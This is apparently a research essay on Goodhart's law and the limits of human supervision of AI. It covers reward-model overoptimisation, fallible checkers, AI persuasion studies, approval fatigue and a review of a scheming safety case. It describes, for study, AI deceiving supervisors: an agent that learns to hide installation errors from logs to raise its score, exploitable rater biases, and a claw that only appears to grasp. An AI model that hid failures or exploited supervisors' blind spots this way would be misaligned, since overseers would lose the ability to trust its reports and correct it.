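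The supervisor is equally competent in every row. Someone who tested the process by accepting one action in 59 would see it work well and would almost never encounter an action from the unfamiliar subject. But if the selection is only five times as strict as in the third row, the average goes from good to bad. This example depends on the unfamiliar actions being worse to begin with. If they were as good on average as the others, strict selection would bring the true value back down only to slightly above zero.

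Reversals can also happen without any special region, if very large errors are common enough. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if its extreme values become rarer more slowly than any exponential curve, as in a power law. The normal distribution is light-tailed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied actions whose true value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and whose errors are independent of that value and follow a power law. As selection gets stricter, the average true value of the selected actions rises, then falls sharply and ends up back at 0.5, the average with no selection.

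The fall occurs because, when errors follow a power law, the larger an error has to be, the further it tends to exceed that minimum. Suppose the lowest accepted score is 10 and the error's density falls off as the power 3.5. An action with a true value of 1 is accepted only if its error is at least 9, and its score then exceeds the cut-off by 6 on average. An action with a true value of 0 needs an error of at least 10, but its score then exceeds the cut-off by 6.7 on average. The worst accepted actions therefore tend to have the highest scores, and raising the cut-off removes a larger share of the good actions than of the bad ones.

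For small errors of this kind, El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that the trouble can begin once the selected share falls to about √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between score and true value across all actions. With a correlation of 0.99, it would be unwise to select a smaller share than the top 14%. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. These figures come from a setting where true value has a ceiling and error does not. When true value also followed a power law, with a somewhat thinner tail than the error's, the trouble in their worked case began only at around the top one in four million. When true value had the thicker tail, the score became an almost perfect guide to true value among the top-scoring actions.

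### Benign, weak and strong forms

Majka and El-Mhamdi classify these outcomes by what finally happens to true value as selection becomes as strict as possible.

| Form of Goodhart's law | True value under ever stricter selection | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Rises to its maximum, and the score stays informative | Heavy-tailed V, light-tailed D |
| Benign | Rises to its maximum, but score and true value become uncorrelated among the top actions | V and D both normal |
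| Weak | Stays below its maximum | Light-tailed V, independent heavy-tailed D |
| Strong | Falls to its minimum | Heavy-tailed D, largest for the worst actions |

The earlier paper called the law strong whenever the correlation between score and true value turned negative among the top actions, so its power-law example is strong by that definition but weak by the one used in the table.

The correlation disappears in the benign form because the top actions all have nearly the same score. The remaining differences in score are mostly error, even though all of these actions are excellent.

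The labels describe a limit, which can be misleading about any search that someone could actually run. The example of the unfamiliar subject is technically benign because the expected true value becomes positive again at scores above 75, but fewer than one action in 10⁵⁵ scores that high.

In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example of the strong form, true value has a minimum of zero, and the worse an action is, the larger the supervisor's error in its favour tends to be. For one choice of tail, doubling the lowest accepted score divides the expected true value by four. Expected true value falls even faster when the error's tail is lighter, because an extreme error is then stronger evidence of a very bad action. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a worse case, in which true value has no minimum and falls without limit. The errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of true value, and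 only the thickness of the tail differs, so a supervisor could measure the average error and its variance without detecting the problem.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a system that affects the person judging it. An algorithm recommends content for 100 rounds to a user whose tastes drift towards what they have already consumed. The designers choose among 100,000 versions of the algorithm using a measure of the user's satisfaction that underestimates this drift. Across versions, the measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the user's real satisfaction. The best version had a true value of 56,539, while the version with the highest score had a true value of 986. They don't regard such a simple model as compelling evidence, but it shows that a measure can correlate well with real satisfaction across versions and still give its highest score to a very poor one.

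Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if a score's errors are independent of true value and have light enough tails, harder selection raises true value without limit, provided that true value itself has no ceiling. If the errors have heavy tails, true value returns to the average of the unselected outputs. To see which case real scores resemble, they used two open reward models of the time, with about 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 sequences written by a language model. Most of the results looked roughly normal, though the larger model's scores for random text could have had either kind of tail. An automated search for inputs with extreme scores reached only about 2.2, compared with about 0.3 for the language model's ordinary output.

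The reward models looked light-tailed, which is mildly reassuring. But Kwa and colleagues measured scores and had to infer the errors, they could search only a minute part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, and tests on reward models don't show how a human reader's errors are distributed. The assumption that errors are independent of true value is a bigger problem, and they think real reward models violate it. In their example, true value follows a standard normal distribution, and the supervisor judges perfectly except when true value lies between −1 and 1, where the errors have a standard deviation of 2. High scores then come far more often from overrated mediocre actions than from excellent ones. As selection gets stricter, the average true value of the selected actions falls toward zero, even though the errors have light tails and average zero at every level of true value.

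*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that the strong form is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI, because the milder forms require narrow conditions that a real score is unlikely to meet. The mathematics doesn't establish this, because the strong form also requires a demanding condition, that the largest errors favour the worst actions. If errors are merely independent and heavy-tailed, selection can at worst undo its own benefit in the limit. Manipulation is a better reason to expect the strong form under human supervision. An action that manipulates the supervisor's beliefs can earn a very high score with no true value, so bad actions may well have large errors in their favour.

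### Measuring search strength

Experiments on selection need a measure of how hard a process selects. The simplest process is *best-of-n*: an AI writes n answers to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the AI returns the one with the highest score. The KL divergence between the selected answers and the original model's answers is then

log n − (n − 1)/n nats,

where log is the natural logarithm and a nat is about 1.44 bits. To see why, let q be the share of the model's answers that a given answer outscores. Choosing the best of n makes that answer n × qⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as before. KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the selected answers, which is log n + (n − 1) × (average log q). The average of log q among winners is −1/n, which gives the formula.

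Best-of-10 comes to 1.4 nats, best-of-1,000 to 5.9 and best-of-60,000 to 10. Each tenfold increase in n adds about 2.3 nats once n is large.

KL divergence is an imperfect measure of search strength, since an AI can exploit a rare, enormous error in the score without moving far from the original model. Suppose one in a million of the original model's answers has a flaw that earns it a score of ten million. An AI that gives such an answer one time in a thousand raises its average score by about 10,000 and moves only about 0.006 nats from the original model. The quality of its other 999 answers doesn't change. Kwa and colleagues prove that when scores are heavy-tailed, an AI can always reach an arbitrarily high average score with arbitrarily little KL divergence.

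### The rise and fall of the gold score

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true value changes as selection gets stronger. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels, then optimised language models from the GPT-3 series against the smaller reward models. The large reward model's score, which they called the gold score, stood in for V.

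The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the small model's score went on rising. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score closely followed

- d × (α − β × d) for best-of-n, and
- d × (α − β × log d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α sets how fast the gold score climbs at first, and β sets how strongly it then declines. Both constants depend on factors such as the size of the reward model. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β, so the whole gain is lost at four times the KL divergence of the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

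Independent normal errors cannot explain the fall, because with them, by the first formula in this section, the gold score would always rise with the small model's score. Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mainly from answers unlike any the reward model saw in training. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. Kwa and colleagues also suspect that error and true value are not independent.

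Larger reward models and more training data both raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation. Under some simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that training a new reward model k times during optimisation, on feedback about the AI's latest answers, would add β × d × log k to the final gold score. This would offset part of the decline but would not recover the shortfall from ordinary noise in the scores.

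They also compared two sizes of the AI under optimisation, with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation. Both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between the two scores. This suggests that a more capable AI does not necessarily overoptimise more, since greater capability did not by itself make it search harder. But the researchers tested only two sizes, and they thought neither model could actively manipulate its score. They warned that their curves might not hold for models that could.

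The experiment is also limited to measuring how far a small reward model departs from a large one. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up cannot detect when a person prefers an answer that only looks right, which is the error that matters most to the argument against supervision.

### How much search a set of ratings can support

If the peak comes where the reward model runs out of reliable knowledge, more ratings should move it outwards. The limit that Aouad and colleagues proved, which rises only slowly with M, the number of human comparisons, shows by how much. In full, the gain in average true reward over the original AI is at most

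σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Here σ is the standard deviation of true reward across responses, K is the KL divergence in nats, and p is the share of all responses that suit a given prompt.

Each term in the minimum is a separate limit on the gain. Even an AI that knew the true reward perfectly could gain at most σ√(2K) by moving K nats. M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The best of that many normal draws beats the average by at most about σ√(2 log(2pM)), and as far as anyone can tell, responses that nobody compared are no better than average. Once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), further search does not raise this upper limit.

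A thousandfold increase in comparisons raises log(1 + 2pM) by about log 1,000, so it supports only about 6.9 more nats of search, which is about a thousandfold increase in n for best-of-n. The number of comparisons therefore has to grow roughly in proportion to the number of answers the AI considers. This is hard to achieve when the AI makes plans, because the number of possible plans multiplies with every added step.

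The theorem predicts a plateau, with no decline after it. Like Marklund and colleagues' main theorem, it treats rewards as unrelated to one another, so trained models might behave differently. To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of human raters and trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. They then applied best-of-n with up to 8,192 answers per prompt, on prompts the models had not seen.

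The highest gold reward grew about as slowly as the theory predicts. For the smallest model, a curve in √(log M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation between training runs, compared with 80.3% for a curve in √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. A curve in log M fitted almost as well, at 99.0%, so the result is stronger evidence against fast growth than for the exact formula. The pattern also held when the researchers added noise that reversed about a third of the labels. They have not yet tested it with human preferences, or with an AI that is trained on the scores; the AI they tested only uses the scores to pick among its answers.

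Aouad and colleagues found the best n for each reward model by looking at the gold reward. A developer who has only the imperfect score cannot find the best n this way, because that score keeps rising after the gold reward peaks. Maier and colleagues conclude that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, so they call for a limit on optimising general-purpose AI. Their claim is too strong where a trustworthy measure exists, since Gao and colleagues used results from weaker search to forecast a stretch of the gold reward curve. It is more convincing where the AI might mislead even the best available judge of true value.

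### Checkers that only pass or fail

Supervisors often approve or reject instead of giving a number, and so do automatic checks such as the tests that programmers write for code. Let p be the chance that a single answer from the AI is correct, and f the chance that the checker passes a wrong answer. If the checker passes every correct answer, the share of accepted answers that are correct is

p / (p + (1 − p) × f).

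If a checker passes one wrong answer in ten, f is 0.1, and the result depends heavily on how hard the task is for the AI.

| Chance that one answer is correct (p) | Share of accepted answers that are correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 91% |
| 10% | 53% |
| 1% | 9% |

The checker is equally good in each row. On the hardest task, an AI that keeps trying will get an answer accepted after about nine attempts on average, and that answer will almost certainly be wrong. Extra attempts make an acceptance more likely, but they don't change the share of accepted answers that are correct. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) concludes that a fallible checker limits accuracy no matter how much computing is used.

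The experiment used two sets of short programming tasks. The original tests for each task served as the checker, and a much larger hidden set of tests was used to determine which answers were correct. One accepted program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but also turned decimals into whole numbers. The original tests contained only whole numbers, so they missed the fault. Weaker models' accepted answers were wrong more often, and for many of these models even unlimited attempts could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o.

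When Stroebl and colleagues set the penalty for accepting a wrong answer at four times the benefit of accepting a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in that comparison. With a high enough penalty, it was zero. Extra attempts add little because an AI solves the easy tasks in its first few. The remaining tasks are mostly ones where p is low, so acceptance is weak evidence that the answer is correct.

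A checker that never passes a wrong answer (f = 0) has no such ceiling, because every accepted answer is correct however low p is and however hard the AI searches. Stroebl and colleagues give programs that check formal mathematical proofs as an example. With any other checker, f has to fall along with p to keep the same share of accepted answers correct. At p = 1%, keeping 91% of them correct would take a checker that passes only about one wrong answer in a thousand.

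The value of f also depends on which model is answering. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, reanalysed the programming data across 17 models and found that the share of wrong answers that pass the original tests rises with ability, from 1.5% for the small open model Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because a stronger model gives far fewer wrong answers, so its accepted answers are more often correct even though its wrong answers are harder to catch. On tasks where each model had a 10% chance of being right, those rates would make 88% of Vicuna-7B's accepted answers correct, but only 26% of GPT-4o's. Some of the rise may come from the tasks, since those a strong model still gets wrong may be mostly ones that the tests cover badly.

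With reward models, the effect depended on how the passing score was set. Iyengar compared wrong answers to competition mathematics problems from a larger and a smaller version of Llama 3.1. At a fixed passing score, the larger version's wrong answers passed more often under 16 of 19 reward models. Iyengar then reset the passing score for each version so that 90% of its correct answers passed, and the larger version's wrong answers passed more often under only 9 of the 19, about what chance would give. A supervisor can make this correction only with a sample of answers whose correctness is already known.

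Iyengar's results also apply to an AI that returns its highest-scoring answer. As the number of attempts grows, the chance that this answer is correct approaches the share of correct answers at the very top of the score range. A score's average accuracy can be a poor guide to that share. Choosing answers by a score that combines several weaker checkers gave a correct answer 86% to 93% of the time on the mathematics problems, but only about 43% of the time on a set of hard science questions. Accepting any answer that a single AI judge had passed did better on the science questions, at 46% to 49%.

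Adding judges helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. On the science questions, taking a majority of nine judgements instead of one cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter. On the mathematics problems, it raised acceptance of wrong answers slightly, from 50.7% to 53.4%, because the judges made many of the same mistakes. A third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of the eight AI judges.

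## Where human judgement can be exploited

Selecting actions strongly for a supervisor's score does harm only if the supervisor greatly overrates some bad actions, and does so reliably enough for a search to find them. The AI judges in Iyengar's experiments made such errors: many of them accepted the same wrong answers. The argument against relying on supervision rests on the assumption that people make such errors too.

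### Noise and exploitable error

Suppose a supervisor rates answers out of 100, and each rating is typically off by about 10 points for reasons unrelated to the answer, such as mood or hunger. The average of 100 such ratings is typically off by only 1 point, and a reward model trained on many ratings benefits in much the same way. This is why Aouad and colleagues could reverse about a third of their labels and still see the same pattern. Now suppose the supervisor also adds 10 points to any answer that sounds confident. Averaging doesn't remove those 10 points, so an AI can gain them on every answer by learning to sound confident.

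An AI can exploit a supervisor's mistaken approvals if something it can observe or control predicts them. A supervisor might, for example, miss one fault in ten. If the misses are random, a faulty plan wins approval 10% of the time and a sound plan nearly always does, so training on the approvals still favours sound plans. If all the misses fall in the last six minutes of each hour, a faulty plan submitted then will always pass. The supervisor catches 90% of faults in both cases, but the AI can exploit the errors only in the second, by timing its submissions.

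### The argument from limited resistance

Yudkowsky expects human supervisors to have large exploitable errors. In the comment that introduces his sentence machine, he argues that people's ability to recognise good arguments holds up only against a certain intensity of search. In his account, persuaders and listeners evolved together, as persuaders gained by getting others to believe whatever suited the persuader and listeners gained by telling sound arguments from unsound ones. They reached a rough balance at the level of persuasion people could manage at the time. There was no selection pressure to resist much stronger persuaders, because nobody met one.

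The sentence machine is useful only if people rate its sentences more highly than those a person would write. Yudkowsky infers that it must search harder than a person does for sentences that will be rated highly. He concludes that if it searches hard enough, it will almost certainly break the operator's judgement, perhaps in ways nobody could understand. He suggests that social media may already do something similar on a smaller scale, by spreading whichever ideas best overcome people's judgement, much as dense populations breed more virulent diseases.

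The evolutionary part of this argument is conjecture, because nobody has measured how persuasive ancestral politicians were or how closely listeners' defences matched them. But the argument needs only the weaker premise that human judgement has never faced persuaders much stronger than human beings. That premise supports the conclusion that human judgement may fail against such persuaders, but doesn't show that it will.

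Human judgement might hold up better than Yudkowsky expects. Some defences don't depend on the persuader's skill. A person who never sends money to strangers is as safe from a brilliant swindler as from a clumsy one, although a supervisor who refused everything would get no use out of the AI. Advertisers, preachers and swindlers have also spent centuries copying what works, so people already face persuasion techniques that took far more searching to find than any one person could do. And people can support their judgement by writing things down, calculating and asking colleagues.

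Yudkowsky's argument would be weaker if AI systems were no more persuasive than the best human persuaders, if they persuaded people much better when they were right than when they were wrong, or if selecting harder for persuasiveness stopped producing gains. Researchers have begun to test all three. But an AI can also win false approval without persuading anyone, because supervisors rarely see everything it does.

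### When the supervisor sees only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out what RLHF teaches an AI when raters see only part of its behaviour. In their model, a full course of events s has a true value V(s). The supervisor sees only an observation o, such as a log file, and forms a belief B(s′ | o) about which courses of events s′ could have produced it. The score is the average true value over those possibilities:

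U(s) = Σ B(s′ | o) × V(s′).

If events fully determine what the supervisor observes, RLHF with unlimited ratings learns to score events by exactly how good they look to the supervisor, apart from a constant. It therefore trains the AI to maximise this score.

One of their examples is an agent that installs graphics drivers and then tries to install CUDA, a software package that needs them. The agent can add an instruction that keeps error messages out of the log. If the installation then fails, the log looks the same as if the agent had installed the drivers and stopped. The table uses their reward values, with an extra penalty of 5 for hiding a failure. It assumes that a supervisor who finds nothing about CUDA in the log thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent hid a failure.

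| What happens after the drivers install | True value (V) | Score (U) |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA installs | 11 | 11 |
| CUDA fails and the log shows the error | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA fails and the agent hides the error | −9 | 0 |
| The agent does not try to install CUDA | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the installation succeeds 80% of the time. An agent that logs its errors averages 8 in both true value and score, while an agent that hides them averages 7 in true value but 8.8 in score. RLHF will therefore train the agent to hide its errors, even though nobody intended this and the agent doesn't need to model the supervisor's mind.

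A more suspicious supervisor can prevent this. If hiding a failure carries an extra penalty of r, hiding no longer benefits the agent once the supervisor's suspicion exceeds 5/(5 + r), which is 50% in this example. Lang and colleagues trained simulated agents at various levels of suspicion and penalty, and the agents switched from hiding errors to logging them at exactly the threshold this formula gives.

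But a supervisor's suspicion can also teach the agent the wrong behaviour. Suppose the installation succeeds only 20% of the time, so the agent would do best to install the drivers and stop, which has a true value of 1. A supervisor who is 60% sure that a silent log conceals a failure scores that choice at −5. Trying the installation with full logging has a score and a true value of −1, so RLHF teaches the agent to attempt an installation that will probably fail, just to show that it isn't hiding anything.

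Lang and colleagues call hiding the errors *deceptive inflation*: the policy scores higher than the truly best policy, and the supervisor overestimates it more. They call the needless installation *overjustification*: the policy gives up true value so that the supervisor underestimates it less. They prove that if the truly best policy doesn't get the top score, any policy that does must show at least one of these faults.

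The agent can exploit the error in this example because the supervisor makes it every time the log shows nothing. The supervisor averages correctly over the possibilities, but errs because their belief stays fixed while the agent changes. Lang and colleagues point out that a perfect reasoner who knew the agent's exact policy would not be misled on average. A 10% suspicion might be about right for an agent that seldom hides errors, but it becomes far too low once training has taught the agent to hide every one.

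### Working out what the supervisor believed

If developers knew what a supervisor believed had happened, they could interpret the ratings correctly. When raters rewarded the simulated claw for hovering in front of the ball, they thought they were rewarding a grasp. A system with this information could have treated their approval as a reward for grasping and learned to grasp.

Lang and colleagues tried this in four small test cases where ordinary RLHF had failed. A version that was given the supervisor's beliefs found the best policy in three. In the fourth, the ratings did not contain enough information, because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. No number of ratings can therefore show how much the supervisor would value each kind of success separately.

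Specifying a person's beliefs about every possible course of events is infeasible. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, assume instead that people think in terms of features, such as "the code works" or "the data is safe". Each feature has a value to the person, and a rating is the sum of those values, each weighted by how strongly the person believes the feature is present. If supervisors always believe either that both of those features are present or that neither is, the AI can infer only the sum of the two values from their ratings. If it can produce working code that endangers the data, it can't learn from the ratings how bad that would be. Lang and Forré prove that this ambiguity disappears if the beliefs that raters form across all the observations are varied enough to cover every combination of features that can occur.

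Lang and Forré suggest using large AI models to construct a sufficiently rich model of human beliefs, but their work is theoretical and they leave experiments to others. The approach also requires knowing the supervisor's beliefs at least approximately. That gets harder if the AI can change those beliefs by telling the supervisor what it has done, a case that Lang and colleagues deliberately left out. Their example is an AI that manages someone's assets and falsely assures the owner that the assets are growing.

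### How well AI persuades people

The best direct comparison of human and AI persuaders is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader, and rated their agreement again. They did not know whether the persuader was a person or an AI. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

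The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research, and could earn bonuses for persuading people.

| Persuader | Average shift in agreement, compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
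| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| AI models | about 13 | – |

The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. It let them practise against the AI and see what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Their average shift in the next round was 9.7 points, still 4.1 behind the AI. None of the 275 people tested in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's. In the fourth experiment, an AI that asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to charity raised donations by 21 pence per person, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers.

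So conversation can change people's views more than human persuaders had managed, as one would expect from Yudkowsky's argument. But the AI's advantage seems to have come from the volume of text it produced, with no sign of an argument that people could not resist. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it exactly tied with the coached debaters. Under those limits, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37, and across the groups, persuaders who made more claims changed people's views more.

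Most of the effect also faded, from an original shift of 12.9 points to 1.9 points five to ten months later. But even a temporary shift matters if it leads a supervisor to wrongly approve an irreversible action.

### Whether false claims persuade as well as true ones

Changing someone's mind does not necessarily attack their judgement. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses that process by deceiving them. If people were moved only by sound reasons, a persuasive AI would be good for supervision.

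Participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments were poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' impression that the persuader had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were also about equally associated with changes in opinion. Participants could not have checked dozens of claims in a quarter of an hour, but a supervisor with more time might do better.

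Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued for or against it and was allowed to lie. The AI could substantially raise or lower belief in the theory, and the truth had no consistent advantage. Participants even rated the AI as more informative when it argued for the theory.

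Other results from the same experiments were more encouraging. Very large changes in belief were more common when the AI argued against the conspiracy than when it argued for it, and later corrections reversed the effect of the false arguments. Instructing the AI to use only accurate information made it far worse at promoting conspiracies. Truth therefore has some advantage, but little of it came from the listener's judgement during the conversation, since the listener supplied neither the correction nor the instruction.

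### Persuasion as models grow and selection gets stronger

Larger models are more persuasive, but the gain is gradual. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people in Britain. Each tenfold increase in the computing used to train a model added about 1.6 points to its effect on opinion. Among models that commercial developers had refined in their own ways, the researchers found no reliable link between size and persuasiveness. Two versions of GPT-4o thought to be the same size differed by 3.5 points, twice the gain expected from a tenfold increase in computing. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) also found differences between seven leading models, though as a group they were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

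The 2025 experiments also included a direct search against human judgement. The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change the listener's opinion, then used it to pick the best of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. This best-of-n search is weak, at about 1.6 nats per reply for n = 12, but it still added 2.3 points to the persuasive effect of open models and raised one small model's effect from about 6 points to about 9. The average gain for commercial models was only 0.6 points, perhaps because their replies varied less.

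The researchers checked 466,769 claims and found that where training and prompting methods made the AI more persuasive, they also systematically made it less accurate. The argument against supervision predicts this pattern, since it holds that optimising an AI for a score based on human belief makes it less truthful. But the gains in persuasiveness so far are modest and steady, and do not look like the sudden collapse of human judgement that Yudkowsky expects from a much more intense search.

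### Covert persuasion

An AI's persuasiveness in an experiment may be a poor guide to its influence in ordinary use. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and had 3,160 people use it. For the first four weeks, it had no instructions to argue about universal basic income, the policy under study. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's view of that policy whenever the subject could come up naturally. Another group used an unmodified chatbot, then had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

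The eight weeks of covert argument shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation shifted it by 0.36. In terms of votes on a hypothetical ballot proposal, these are shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points. The 1-point shift is too small to distinguish from zero, although the covert effect on the researchers' full three-question scale was statistically significant.

Part of the reason is that the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the users it was supposed to persuade never encountered the subject. But even those who did moved by only about 0.07 standard deviations. A passing mention is also much weaker than a sustained case, and the sentences about basic income came to a median of 54 words per covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Even so, users of the covert chatbot rated it as slightly more biased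 and were less willing to keep using it.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues more broadly that the strong effects in studies have not shown up in the world at large. This is good evidence against the fear that chatbots are quietly controlling public opinion, but it is less reassuring about supervision. A chatbot has to wait for a user to mention economics, whereas an AI that seeks approval presents its case every time. Such an AI is closer to the open persuader, which moved participants by 21 points even though they could tell it was trying to persuade them. They rated it far higher on whether it was trying to persuade them than people who had an ordinary chat rated theirs.

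In other ways, a supervisor may be harder to persuade than the participants in these experiments. Velez and colleagues chose basic income as a topic because few people have firm views on it, whereas a supervisor may know the subject well, have something to lose and be able to check the facts. None of these experiments measured how often an AI can talk a trained supervisor into approving a harmful action.

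### Attention and approval fatigue

Supervisors can also fail just by not looking closely. Mitchell and colleagues describe *approval fatigue*, in which people who repeatedly approve an agent's requests stop paying attention to what they are approving. The person overseeing an agent is often also its user, who wants the task finished. They must judge each request while keeping track of a long plan, the agent's tools and everything it has done.

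Several known biases make human judgement easier to exploit. *Automation bias* leads people to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. *Anchoring* makes them more likely to agree with a recommendation they see before forming their own view. Experienced programmers who oversee coding agents take shortcuts too, such as assuming that an agent will follow its plan or that code is correct because it passes its tests.

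In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an *irony of automation*. As an automated system takes over more of a job, its operator gets less practice and loses track of the situation. The operator is then least prepared to step in when it matters most. Mitchell and colleagues argue that this now applies to AI agents. If they are right, supervisors may not only fail to keep up as the AI improves but also get worse at supervising.

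An AI can exploit many of these lapses because it controls much of what causes them. It can affect how many requests a supervisor sees, how long they are, when they arrive and how confidently it words them. It can benefit without knowing any psychology. Mitchell and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which a tired supervisor approves plans that read smoothly, developers treat those approvals as signs of success, and training produces more plans that are easy to skim. These plans give the supervisor even less reason to look closely.

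They present this loop as a possibility and do not estimate how often people overseeing agents miss faults. Their evidence comes mostly from older kinds of automation, studies of chatbot users and developers' accounts of their own work. They consider the objection that people will adapt, as people learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that users of a search engine evaluate its results, whereas users of an agent are asked to authorise actions while it is still working.

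Anthropic reported that users approve 97% of its programming agent's requests, which means they refuse 30 of every 1,000. If those 30 were the only bad requests, users caught all of them, but if 300 were bad, they caught at most 10%.

To measure detection, someone has to know which requests are bad. Mitchell and colleagues recommend *canaries*, known errors that an organisation plants in an agent's output to see whether the supervisor catches them. A supervisor who catches 45 of 50 has a detection rate of about 90% for errors of that kind. The rate could be much lower for errors that training has favoured because earlier supervisors missed them. A canary test therefore measures exploitable error only if the people who plant the canaries search for weaknesses as hard as the AI does.

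### A safety case that relied on oversight

Developers sometimes rely on human oversight without measuring how well it works. In its safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro (a structured argument that the model is safe enough for a given use), Google DeepMind argued that the model could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. One premise was that people working under the company's normal oversight cannot cause severe harm. The company inferred that an AI under similar oversight would have to be as good at concealment as the most skilled humans to cause such harm, and its tests suggested that the model was not.

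Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, found little support for that premise. DeepMind had described its evidence as threat modelling and examples, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph asserting that oversight of employees had worked in the past. The case also did not specify what the oversight consisted of in practice. The reviewers added that an AI differs from an employee in relevant ways, since it works faster and can produce more than people can realistically review. They also noted that human overseers are vulnerable to automation bias, fatigue, time pressure and manipulation by the model's output.

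In two cases, a single software change passed through ordinary controls and caused severe harm. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Nobody was hiding anything in either case, so an AI might not need exceptional stealth to do serious damage.

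These were accidents, so they don't show how often reviewers would miss a deliberately harmful change. DeepMind had itself acknowledged some of the doubts about oversight. The safety case's reviewers could not tell whether the company had used it to decide on deployment or had published it only as research. They held it to the standard for a deployment decision, which requires a developer to show that its oversight works before relying on it.

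## How training and planning each find ways to mislead supervisors

Weaknesses in a supervisor's judgement do harm only if something finds them. Training can find them by trial and error, because it reinforces behaviour that scored well, whether or not the behaviour deserved it. An AI can also find them by planning, if it works out beforehand what its supervisor will approve. A planning AI must represent somewhere that it is misleading someone, so a supervisor who could read its reasoning might catch it. An AI that training has shaped to mislead may never represent this, so reading its reasoning might not expose it.

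*AI Deception* (2025), a survey led by researchers at Peking University, defines deception by its effects, not by the intent to mislead that the word usually implies. An AI deceives when its output gives someone a false belief, the person acts reasonably on that belief, and the action serves the AI's objective. A plain mistake doesn't count, because the AI gains nothing from it. This definition covers misleading behaviour from both training and planning, and it suits experiments because researchers can observe effects more easily than intentions. It fits very simple systems badly, because its formal version compares the person's belief with the AI's own, and such systems may not have beliefs.

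### Training without any aim to mislead

The standard example of training that misleads supervisors is a simulated claw that only seemed to grasp a ball. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes the original team's explanation. The agent began by acting at random, and from time to time a person saw two short clips of its behaviour and chose the one that came closer to the goal. A movement that carried the claw between the camera and the object would have looked more like a grasp than one that missed, so people would have preferred it and training would have made similar movements more common. The team solved the problem by adding visual cues that helped people judge depth.

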